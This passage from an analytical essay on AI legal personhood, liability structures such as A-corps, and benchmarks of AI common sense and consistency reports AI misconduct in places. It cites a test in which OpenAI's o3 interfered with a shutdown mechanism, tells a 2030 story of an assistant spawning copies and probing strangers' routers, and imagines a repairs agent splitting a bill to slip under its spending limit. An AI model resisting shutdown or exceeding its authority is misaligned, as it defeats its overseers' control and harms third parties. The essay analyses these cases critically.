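They largely created this conflict by setting such a low bar for understanding. The test in the Mental Capacity Act is whether someone can follow an explanation and use it, which takes far more than storing sensor readings. If storing readings were enough, a smoke alarm with a memory chip would meet much of the test for legal capacity. A simple trial of the smart home's understanding would be to have the resident go to bed while a visitor is still cooking. A system that knew why an unattended stove is dangerous would leave the stove on.

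Their solution distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. You may not know the colour of a ball in a closed box, but it already has one, and looking will tell you. Your friend's reply to an idea you haven't had yet, they say, doesn't exist anywhere. They identify this openness with quantum physics, in which even perfect knowledge of a system's present state doesn't let you predict its future exactly. They define a decision as something that resolves this second kind of uncertainty. An ordinary computer follows a set path from input to output, and even its "random" numbers usually come from an algorithm. They conclude that no classical AI, meaning AI that runs on ordinary computers, can decide anything or attach meaning to anything, however complex it becomes. On their view, it should no more be treated as the responsible party than a robber's car should.

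If someone replaced the random-number program with a chip that measures single atoms or photons, the system's output would no longer be predetermined, and Melnikova and Surov accept that the system would then make real decisions under this definition. But the only candidate for the decision-maker is a particle inside the chip, and they point out that an atom responds to the local magnetic field and knows nothing of the question. They compare it to an infant in an aircraft cockpit, who can press buttons creatively without understanding what they do. After a crash, investigators would look for the adults responsible. So the system would make decisions in their sense, but the chip would not give it legal capacity.

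That verdict is sensible, but it shows that the definition has little to do with accountability. Two banks could use the same loan program and break ties at random, one with an algorithm and the other with a quantum chip. They would treat applicants alike and could give the same reasons, yet under the definition only the second bank's program would decide anything. Chance also tends to make a choice harder to attribute to the person who made it. If Solum's trustee tossed a coin to choose between the widow and the nephew, both could complain that it had failed to decide.

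The theory is also correct only if human decisions depend on quantum effects, and Melnikova and Surov report no experiment showing that they do. They cite researchers who describe human judgment with the mathematics of quantum theory, but such equations could fit people's choices even if the brain worked like a classical machine. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the relevant quantum states would break down in the brain in less than a trillionth of a second, whereas a nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Others have disputed his assumptions. Melnikova and Surov add that law and morality would lose their foundation if nobody had free will, but that isn't evidence that people have it. Courts haven't had to settle the question, since neither the capacity test nor the insanity defence requires anyone to examine the physics of a defendant's brain.

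Melnikova and Surov end up needing a test anyway. If quantum computers could one day represent something like a traffic accident, someone would have to find out whether the system understood it, and an ordinary language model attached to the system could produce all of its answers. They therefore call for a test that a system cannot pass by imitation. Like the Chinese Room, their argument may show that behaviour can't prove what goes on inside a machine, but it gives a court no better way to find out what a particular system can do.

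### Duties without minds

The opposing camp takes companies as its model, since they owe taxes, wages and damages although they have no minds.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) develops this into a detailed proposal. It begins with a story set in 2030, in which an AI assistant offers to speed up a user's slow internet connection and the user taps "Yes". The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI visits the user, whose home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the agent that authorised one of the connections.

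The law would need two kinds of identification to deal with this. "Thin" identity ties each AI action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into separate units with stable goals of their own, so that the law can penalize the unit that did the harm. Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough. They ask readers to imagine that a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can hold only Walmart liable. Often the company could not have known about the rampage or prevented it, but the employee could have prevented it by choosing not to act.

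Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. It would work as follows:

1. The owners register the A-corp and disclose who they are. It can then hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
2. The owners give a secret digital key to an AI manager, which can use it to act for the A-corp.
3. The manager issues limited permissions to other agents. One may look at network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100.
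4. Before a bank or supplier deals with an agent, it checks the agent's permission against a public registry.
5. Anything an agent does with a valid permission counts as the A-corp's act. The A-corp cannot argue that a subordinate agent exceeded its authority.

Nobody has to work out how many agents are inside an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corp to become a coherent unit by itself, because agents need money and computing power to achieve anything and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gave an agent with different goals full access to these resources could lose everything, so it will share control cautiously. If the manager's goal is to book a flight to Istanbul, it might let an agent that favours Copenhagen research taxis to the airport and nothing else. Managers will make mistakes, but an A-corp whose manager makes bad ones will run out of money and disappear.

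The state laws that deny personhood to AI might not prevent any of this, because the legal person would be the company, not the software running it. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations whose members govern them through software.

The company analogy has a weakness, however. The law can do without testing a company's mind because it has rules about the people who run the company. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be natural persons, and English courts can disqualify directors who prove unfit. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) makes the related point that companies are groups of human beings whose decisions can ultimately be traced to people, whereas an AI system may be opaque even to its makers. An A-corp would have human owners, but they would not make its daily decisions. The analogy therefore supports giving duties to an organisation with competent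 people in charge, but the competence of an A-corp's managers is in doubt.

Competition would test them in a way, but only after they had started work, and they could harm people before they failed. It would also reward A-corps for keeping their money, which would mean obeying the law only if courts reliably made breaking it expensive. Arbel and colleagues recognise that customers' caution cannot protect a pedestrian, who never chose to deal with the AI that hit them. They think the law should eventually require AI agents to act through registered A-corps. Registration would help the pedestrian find out whom to sue, but it would not make the AI any more careful before the first accident.

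### Would a penalty change anything?

Arbel and colleagues expect AI systems to respond to penalties without fearing them. An agent already changes its approach when a tool is missing or a computer is slow, and they think it will treat the risk of losing money the same way. They have built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal incentives, but the article gives no results from it.

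The prediction is plausible but incomplete. An agent that knew of a fine and needed the money would have a reason to avoid it. But suppose an A-corp could gain $10,000 by breaking into a network, with a 10% chance of having to pay $50,000 in damages. The expected penalty is $5,000, so a manager that cared only about money would go ahead. Human-run companies face the same incentive, though their staff may also have consciences or fear prison. An agent that has to finish a job tonight may also give no weight to a court judgment that arrives next year, unless its goals extend beyond the job.

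So supporters of a test would first want to know whether giving the system a duty changes what it does. A tester could check this in much the same way as with the trustee and the tobacco rule, this time varying the size of the penalty and the chance of detection.

Penalties also have to reach the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to punish both, because otherwise Anna will willingly confess to whatever Betty did.

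Nobody knows which pair of twins two copies of an AI model resemble. Palisade Research tested whether models would interfere with a mechanism for shutting them down, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the researchers changed "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down". Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this increase as a sign that some models extend self-interest to their copies. The models could also be responding to the dramatic wording, since they are trained on many stories about machines that don't want to die.

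The A-corp is meant to make this question unnecessary, because the law would punish the company regardless of its agents' goals. That would work if each A-corp had its own goals. But suppose that copies of one model manage a thousand A-corps and all pursue the same goal, regardless of which copy achieves it. Bankrupting one company would hardly matter to the rest, and the law would have to treat all thousand as a single wrongdoer. The registry would show who owned the companies but not whether they shared a goal, so someone would still have to study the model.

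### Who pays, and who hides

Making an AI system a legal person does little for victims if the system has no money. Chesterman considers a self-driving car that is its own legal person. Its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, which would be "an empty formality if that 'person' owns nothing". He worries that people would "hide behind synthetic fronts", and this fear has already affected policy. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) lists the reasons nothing came of the idea, including its vague scope, lack of practical detail, opposition from industry and the fear that manufacturers would use it to avoid liability.

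An A-corp would at least be able to own things. However, Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they have put in. If an owner puts in $5,000 and the A-corp does $2 million of damage, the victims may recover only $5,000. They could get more if a court "pierced the corporate veil", which means disregarding the company and making the owner pay. Courts can do this when an owner underfunds a company, mixes its money with their own or uses it for fraud, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to do it readily with A-corps. Owners and developers would still be liable for their own negligence.

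Arbel and colleagues would limit liability partly because people would otherwise have less incentive to adopt the A-corp. This partly concedes the critics' point, because the protection for owners is part of the A-corp's appeal. They would drop the limit if it proved harmful, but requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital from the start would be safer. Chesterman prefers a similar approach that doesn't create a new kind of legal person. He would require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for possible harm. Insurance would weaken the A-corp's own incentive to be careful, though, unless insurers charged reckless A-corps higher premiums, which would require some way of measuring how an AI manager behaves.

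Companies run by software could also attract criminals. The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that such companies would be used mainly for crime and that the law should ban them. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would have publicly recorded owners, and that a business could share the liability if it dealt with an agent without checking its registration. This would deter an honest bank from skipping that check, but it would do less to deter two criminals who both prefer to stay anonymous.

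### Personhood as a precaution

Brensing, who runs the AGI Rights Project, has a different reason for acting before a reliable test exists. Nobody can tell whether an advanced AI system is conscious, and he thinks wrongly denying one recognition would be worse, and harder to reverse, than wrongly granting it. Recognising a system that doesn't matter morally would waste money and complicate the law, whereas failing to recognise one that does could allow great suffering, and powerful systems might turn against people. He therefore proposes a limited, revocable form of personhood as a precaution.

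In Brensing's design, an AI system runs an operating company from day to day. A holding company, controlled by a human, owns the operating company, bears ultimate liability and can veto the AI's decisions or shut it down. The operating company must publish quarterly reports and spend half of its net profits on research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. Certain events, such as a breach of criminal law, would immediately suspend the AI's control. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus.

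The human at the top is meant to answer the liability-shield objection, but a holding company usually has limited liability too, so a victim might have to get through two corporate veils instead of one. Brensing relies on courts to pierce them when people use the structure to evade their obligations.

The design also fits his argument badly. If the worry is that an AI might be able to suffer, a company whose owner can switch the AI off does little to protect it. Nor does the proposal really avoid testing. It is for systems that show signs of autonomy, such as pursuing goals independently, planning over long periods and modelling their own abilities, so someone would have to decide whether a given system showed these signs.

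In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain why a company is the wrong legal tool for addressing that worry. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, because they are useful, and can dissolve them when they are not. When a legislature makes a river a legal person, that legal person is strictly an organisation of people with duties towards the river, and the river remains an object. Human beings, by contrast, have what the United Nations calls legal identity. The law recognises them because of what they already are, and cannot take away their basic rights, such as freedom from slavery, for convenience.

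Neither status can turn into the other. A company does not become a human being through years of good conduct, and by the same reasoning the AI in Brensing's pilot could not gradually earn a status like a person's. Alexander and colleagues would keep treating today's AI systems as objects, because they think calling these systems persons would strain the law more than it would help. For some future systems with humanlike abilities, they tentatively prefer legal identity. They expect the law of objects to become incoherent once people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance.

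The distinction limits the argument from companies. A legislature can create a fictional person just because doing so would be useful, without examining the machine, although it would be unwise to let an unexamined machine manage much money. Legal identity, however, depends on what the system itself is like, so anyone who wanted to grant it would need to examine the system for something like the capacities on Hubbard's list.

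### The system that took the test

Copies and updates are just as much of a problem for people who favour testing. Suppose a regulator examines an AI trustee in March and passes it. The developer updates the model in April, and the trust company rewrites the trustee's standing instructions in May. By June the trustee's memory holds months of letters from the widow and the nephew, and it routinely hands work to helper agents built on another company's model. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one until it is unclear whether it is still the same ship. The regulator would have to decide when the pass expired.

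Small changes to an AI system can greatly affect its test results. A persona prompt alone doubled GPT-4.5's score in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. A test result therefore applies to the whole configuration tested, including the model, instructions, tools and memory.

Copying does let a tester examine the same system a thousand times from a fresh start, which nobody can do with a surgeon. The results are good evidence about other copies in the same configuration, but the evidence gets weaker as the copies receive different instructions and build up different memories.

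The A-corp's registry could help here, even for people who reject the rest of the proposal. A regulator could approve one configuration and have the registry accept permissions only from that configuration, so that a bank would refuse an order from an untested version. Software can easily confirm that the model file and instructions are unchanged. Memory is harder to check because it has to change during use, since a trustee that could not remember its beneficiaries' letters would be useless. The regulator would therefore probably have to repeat some of the tests while the system was in service.

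That still leaves the helper agents, which may exist for only a few minutes and come from a developer the regulator has never dealt with. The A-corp rule seems right for them. If the trustee let a helper act in its name, the helper's mistake would count as the trustee's, and the widow could claim her money without anyone having to find out which agent made the mistake.

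## Do AI systems show common sense in practical situations?

Common sense, the everyday knowledge of things and people that almost any adult uses without instruction, is a natural place for a regulator to start when examining an AI trustee. A trustee who knew all of tax law but had no common sense could quickly lose a fortune. Current AI systems show a lot of common sense when they answer questions. On an exam of easy questions that earlier models had gotten wrong, the best systems now answer 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They do worse when they have to be right every time, and there is much less evidence about whether they act sensibly.

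### Why common sense is hard to test

People seldom write common sense down. Penn Engineering's *The Commonalities of Common Sense* gives two examples of rules that people follow without thinking, although some break them. Drivers don't use the pavement to get round a traffic jam, and pedestrians don't stroll into moving traffic. The article quotes the social scientist Duncan Watts, who points out that we all believe we have common sense but rarely have to spell out what it is. Someone writing a test of common sense therefore has no reference book to work from and usually relies on what seems obvious to them.

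A test's author may consider an answer obvious when other people don't. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) cites audits of AI common-sense tests in which new raters disagreed with up to a quarter of the official answers. A model with a perfect score on such a test agrees with the test's author but may still lack common sense.

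Mark Whiting and Watts published a way to measure this disagreement in 2024, in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*. According to *Commonsensicality*, by their laboratory, CSSLab, they analysed ratings of 4,407 short English statements from 2,046 people with varied backgrounds. The statements ranged from "A grain of sand is very small" to proverbs and opinions. Each person saw 50 of them and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

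The two questions matter because common sense is supposed to be shared, and people can rely on shared knowledge only if they know that others have it too. Take the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of the 22 people who rated it, 19 agreed, and 21 expected others to agree. The first figure gives a consensus score, which is 0 for an even split and 100% for unanimity, so 19 out of 22 comes to 73%. The second gives an awareness score of 95%, the share who correctly predicted the majority view. The statement's overall score is the geometric mean of the two:

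$$\sqrt{0.73 \times 0.95} \approx 0.83$$

Plain facts scored about nine points higher than opinions on average, and literal statements scored higher than figures of speech. Nine of 21 raters rejected "Eighty percent of success is showing up", though it sounds like something everyone accepts. When the researchers randomly split the raters into two halves, the correlation between how commonsensical each half found the statements was only 0.60. Watts told SciTechDaily that people feel strongly about common sense but "very often disagree with each other about what it says".

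### Language models take the survey

Nguyen and colleagues put the same two questions to 35 language models and scored each model as if it were another person taking the survey. Respondents score well by agreeing with the human majority and by predicting what the majority thinks. A model can do one without the other. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed with the saying about showing up but correctly predicted that most people would accept it, so it lost credit only for disagreeing.

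Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of the human participants, while Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third. Flan-T5-XXL, a small, old model, did about as well as a version of GPT-4. The scores also did not correspond to which models people preferred to chat with.

These results don't establish that language models lack common sense. Most of the 35 models are several generations old. The majority view is also uncertain for many statements, because only about 23 people rated each one. If 57% of the whole population accepted the saying about showing up, a random group of 21 people would still reject it by majority about a quarter of the time, and a model that agreed with the population would lose credit. Almost all the models did noticeably better when the researchers counted only statements of fact or statements about the physical world.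 For most practical jobs, knowing that water damages ceilings is more useful than agreeing with proverbs, though a trustee who has to deal with a worried widow also needs some social common sense.

For legal purposes, knowing what other people think probably matters more than agreeing with them. Someone with eccentric opinions can still meet negligence law's reasonable-person standard if they know what others expect and act accordingly. The study reveals little about this ability because most of the models gave nearly the same answers to both questions.

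### The trophy and the suitcase

An earlier test tried to avoid the problem of disagreement by using sentences that everyone reads the same way. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test, and named it after Terry Winograd, who had published the first example in 1972. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences such as these:

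- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. Readers see this at once because they know how objects fit into containers. The machine is given one of the two sentences at random and has to say what "it" refers to. A simple trick such as always choosing the nearest noun works for one sentence and fails for the other, so it scores 50%. A persona and slang helped GPT-4.5 a lot in the Turing test, but they would not help here.

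At a 2016 contest to solve Winograd schemas, no system did much better than chance. By November 2019, one had scored 90.1%. The successful systems were language models trained on huge amounts of text and then fine-tuned on similar puzzles. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted something like this in a 2011 email, warning that engineers would find clever techniques for one narrow type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop the challenge, conclude that he was right and that solving the puzzles doesn't show an ability to reason with common sense. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares the outcome with that of the Turing test, which also had weaknesses that a machine could exploit.

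The puzzles had a construct validity problem. A high score on them, as on the bar exam that GPT-4 passed, was weaker evidence of wider knowledge in a machine than in a person.

### Humanity's First Exam

The most demanding recent test of easy questions is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Kelly and colleagues argue that most tests measure the hardest thing a model can do and overlook how often it fails at simple things. In one of the exam's 544 questions, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

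The researchers built the exam in stages:

1. They collected widely shared social-media posts about silly AI mistakes, expanded them into a pilot set of 500 questions, and used that set to identify 23 separate skills.
2. They wrote new questions for each skill and gave them to five models, with four attempts each. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once.
3. Each question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and so simple that a leading model's failure would look absurd. In all, 321 questions met these conditions.
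4. They grouped the final exam into 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same.

Faisal reports that at least three out of four human raters answered each of the original questions correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

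Kelly and colleagues then tested 18 models. The five best got 96% to 98% of the questions right on single tries, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 97.8%. Those five made fewer mistakes than the human raters, but the comparison is rough because the models also answered the variants.

The stricter score gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts. On this measure, the top five models averaged 85.8%. Astra scored 92.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models 18.6%. When one success in four attempts was enough, the top five could solve every family. So they were able to answer every question, but did not do so every time.

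The human raters' 90.8% is for one attempt at one question, while the 86% is a stricter score, so comparing them doesn't show that people are still more reliable. Nobody can know how people would do on the stricter score without asking them to answer 16 times, and people also make mistakes when they are bored.

### An exam made of known weak spots

The second stage of the selection greatly affects what the scores mean. Suppose a collection has 10,000 easy questions, including 200 that at least one model got wrong. If an exam uses only those 200, a new model that misses 3% of the exam has missed six questions. If it can also answer the other 9,800, which every earlier model got right, its error rate on the whole collection is 0.06%. The best models therefore probably answer ordinary easy questions correctly considerably more than 97% of the time.

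The human check, by contrast, makes people look better than they would on a random set of questions, because it leaves out those that two or more of the four raters got wrong. Both choices favour people over machines, which makes it more impressive that the leading models scored higher on single tries.

The way the questions were chosen may also affect how companies rank. Of the five models used to choose them, two were Google's, two were Anthropic's, and one was OpenAI's. If newer models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam may contain slightly more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models. This might explain a little of OpenAI's lead, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

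The exam is still fair for its purpose. Safety inspectors also look hardest at the parts most likely to fail. But to estimate how often an AI trustee would make a silly mistake in a year, a regulator would need a random sample of the tasks trustees actually do.

### Seeing badly and judging badly

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to mistakes in visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that these mistakes included misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

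The 73% partly reflects the mix of questions, since 316 of the 544 (58%) include an image. But the selection of questions that models had failed doesn't fully explain the weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) argues that a test of human-level vision should establish what people can solve without reference to how models perform. It uses 2,876 short image questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, and it also found consistent weaknesses in the models.

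Misperceiving a situation is different from lacking common sense. Someone who takes the wrong coat from a restaurant because it looks just like their own has made a mistake about the facts, and the law doesn't treat them as a thief. That differs from knowing whose coat it is and seeing nothing wrong with taking it. Similarly, a warehouse robot that miscounts boxes needs a better camera or a second check, but one that correctly perceives a sagging shelf and keeps loading it shouldn't be loading shelves at all. Most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam are more like miscounting boxes. Only 16 of the 544 questions fall under common sense and physical reasoning, which covers things like gravity and the fact that objects still exist when nobody can see them.

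The exam results are therefore fairly encouraging for an AI trustee that works mainly with letters and accounts, but less so for a machine that has to find its way around a building.

### From answering to acting

All these tests, like the Turing test, only require the machine to answer questions. Models score lower on tests that require them to do work. In July 2026, The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported that popular models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries. That is far below 97%, but the two figures measure different things. Professional tasks require training that most adults don't have, so a model can fail one for lack of expertise and still have common sense. Leading companies have also released stronger models since then. The result is stronger evidence that exam scores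 overstate how much work a model can do than that models lack common sense.

A test of practical common sense would use jobs that people can do without training. Suppose an AI agent manages repairs in a block of flats and must ask the owner before spending more than $200. At two in the morning, a tenant writes that water is coming through the ceiling. The emergency plumber charges $260, and the owner isn't answering the phone.

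Most adults would first tell the tenant how to turn the water off, which costs nothing and breaks no rule. They would also warn the people upstairs and keep trying to reach the owner. An agent that only reported that the repair was over its spending limit would be obeying the rule without helping. Splitting the bill into two payments of $130 to get under the limit would be resourceful, but people should worry about an agent that did this.

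The tester could use Whiting and Watts's method to choose the test questions, first asking a few hundred people what a caretaker should do in various cases and what they think most others would say. The cases on which people strongly agree, and know that they agree, make fair questions. The tester would then give the agent a simulated inbox, a phone and a payment account, and score what it did with them.

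### When the situation is new

Legal disputes often begin with an event nobody planned for, such as an exchange closing or a grieving passenger applying for a discount after the flight instead of before it. Routine cases seldom reach court because there is little to argue about.

Humanity's First Exam tests only a small part of practical common sense. Its questions are new, and Google keeps 432 of them private so developers can't train on them. But each question has one correct answer, and the variants keep the logic of the original questions, so a model can get full marks without having to detect that its usual approach no longer applies.

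Some models make mistakes when a question is merely reworded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports how models did on reworded questions from standard tests. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the median model got 93.8% right in the original wording but only 77.8% right in every wording. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, it got 49.3% right in the original wording and 18.5% in every wording. Many of these models were probably weak, since the median got only 2.9% on SimpleQA, a quiz of short factual questions. The best current models would presumably do better. Still, new wording is about the mildest kind of unfamiliarity, and a practical problem such as a burst pipe while the owner is away is much less familiar.

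AI systems can, however, handle some problems that nobody has solved before. Kelly and colleagues mention recent advances in mathematics, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, so a system that makes a mistake can find out and try again. But the repairs agent has no comparable way to discover at two in the morning that it has misunderstood the situation, and the ceiling may collapse before the owner wakes up.

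New situations are also harder for people, who may disagree about what to do. If the owner is in hospital and the tenant offers to pay the extra $60 in return for a lower rent next month, some people would accept at once and others would say that an agent has no right to change the rent. A tester who marked either answer wrong would be measuring whether the system agrees with the tester. A fairer tester would accept any answer that a good share of sensible people would give, as with the range of acceptable payments to the widow.

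## Do AI systems decide consistently?

A system is consistent if it makes the same decision when a case is repeated or changed only in ways that shouldn't matter. Even when a case has more than one acceptable answer, the system shouldn't switch between them for no reason. A repairs agent could reasonably accept or refuse the tenant's extra $60. But if it accepts on Monday and refuses the identical offer on Tuesday, the tenant can fairly ask what changed. The best current models are very consistent on some tasks, including a legal problem that 61 American judges got right only about half the time, but much less consistent on long practical tasks.

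There are four kinds of consistency to test:

- The same case repeated: an agent that receives one refund request five times approves it all five times.
- The same case reworded: "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" have the same result.
- Like cases treated alike: two borrowers with the same income and debts get the same answer, whatever their names.
- Rational preference: a buyer who picks tea over coffee and coffee over water also picks tea over water.

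A system can be consistent in one way but not in others. A loan program that rejects everyone called Smith gives each applicant the same answer every time, but it doesn't treat like cases alike.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose two systems each decide correctly 97% of the time. The first makes its errors at random, so any case might go wrong on any attempt. Its chance of getting a case right ten times out of ten is

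$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$$

The second system always fails on the same 3% of cases and never on the rest, so it passes all ten repeats on 97% of cases. These systems would get the same score on an ordinary accuracy test.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, prefer fixed failures, which recur on the same cases, because developers can find those cases and put safeguards around them. Random errors, however, can be reduced by voting. If a system that errs at random 3% of the time decides each case three times and goes with the majority, its error rate falls to about 0.3%. Voting doesn't help a system that fails on the same cases every time. Fixed failures can also be unfair, because the same people lose every time.

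A regulator would also want to know how many successes are enough. If a system's true failure rate is *p* and its trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high *p* could be before such a clean run became a one-in-twenty fluke:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in those 3,000 raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. Testers can run thousands of trials because they can copy the system.

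The formula assumes that the tester draws each trial at random from the situations the system will face in service. Suppose the tester instead writes 30 scenarios and runs each one 100 times. If failures depend on the scenario and not on chance, the repeats add almost no information. The tester effectively has 30 trials, so the bound is about 10%, a hundred times weaker than 3,000 independent trials would give. If none of the 30 scenarios involves a stock exchange closing, the results don't cover that situation.

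### The same request eight times

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of whether agents can repeat their successes. An agent works in customer service for a simulated shop or airline, a second language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up exactly as it should. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per order, so she wants whichever saves her more money.

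Their measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the final score is the average over all tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials has a pass^2 of 28/45, or 62%. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and the same agent's pass@2 is 98%. The older measure suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works. A customer whose refund goes wrong doesn't get to pick the best of several attempts.

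In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but it would succeed eight times in a row on only about 25% of tasks. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have handled some tasks reliably and others erratically or not at all. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides the all-trials score by the single-trial score to separate consistency from skill. A system whose result on each task never varied would score 1, and GPT-4o's figures give about 0.4. These results are hard to compare with human performance, because a clerk who handled the same request eight times would remember the earlier attempts.

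Models have improved a great deal since then, but their consistency has improved less. Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 that other researchers had found to contain errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and handling files. Each model attempted each task five times in the original wording, and they also tried five paraphrases.

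The outcome consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and the overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that handles a refund correctly in three attempts out of five scores only 0.04 on that task, while an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Because five attempts is a small sample, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would average 0.2 rather than 0.

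Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency remained low in all 15 models. Their overall reliability score also covers robustness and how well a model's confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months of releases, that score rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but some did noticeably worse when an instruction was paraphrased.

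The best of the models released since then averaged 86% on the strict repeated-trial score in Humanity's First Exam, but its questions were short and easy. The τ-bench series has newer banking tasks that require agents to look up and apply a bank's rules. At the time of Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra, the company behind the series, reported a best single-attempt score of only about 37% on these tasks. An agent that scores this low needs to become more competent before its consistency becomes a concern.

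### The same lawsuit twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports an element of chance in how language models decide hard cases. As a human parallel, it cites James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court permanently removed from office after he settled a child-custody dispute by tossing a coin.

Researchers took 500 federal appeals in which a three-judge panel had split two to one. They had a model change the names and condense each case to the facts and the best arguments on both sides. They then asked three leading models of 2024 to decide each case 20 times, with temperature, a setting for randomness, at zero. Claude 3.5 sided with each party at least once in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. Most users would expect identical answers at zero temperature. One possible explanation is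 that servers add long lists of rounded numbers in varying orders, which can slightly change the totals. A tiny difference can change a word early in an answer and eventually the verdict.

These figures somewhat overstate the models' inconsistency. A case counted as unstable if even one answer in 20 differed from the rest, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had many cases with only one such answer. All 500 cases had also divided experienced judges. Two judges chosen at random from a panel that split two to one will disagree two times out of three. But that is disagreement between different people, and nobody knows how often one of those judges would have changed sides if they had heard the same case again.

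A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the same interests differently each time. This inconsistency is partly defensible because a close case may have no single right answer, but the losing party would have won on another run. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a 2026 lecture in which the law professor Eric Posner said that in very close cases he wanted a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

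### When only the wording changes

Moral questions are useful for testing wording effects because they often have no agreed answer to memorise. In the first study of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also had a stronger omission bias, meaning they usually favoured doing nothing over acting.

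In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings while the physical action stayed the same. For example, anyone who answers "no" when asked whether a doctor should continue a treatment, and "no" again when asked whether the doctor should stop it, has contradicted themselves. Most of the models tended to answer "no" with either wording, but GPT-4o did not.

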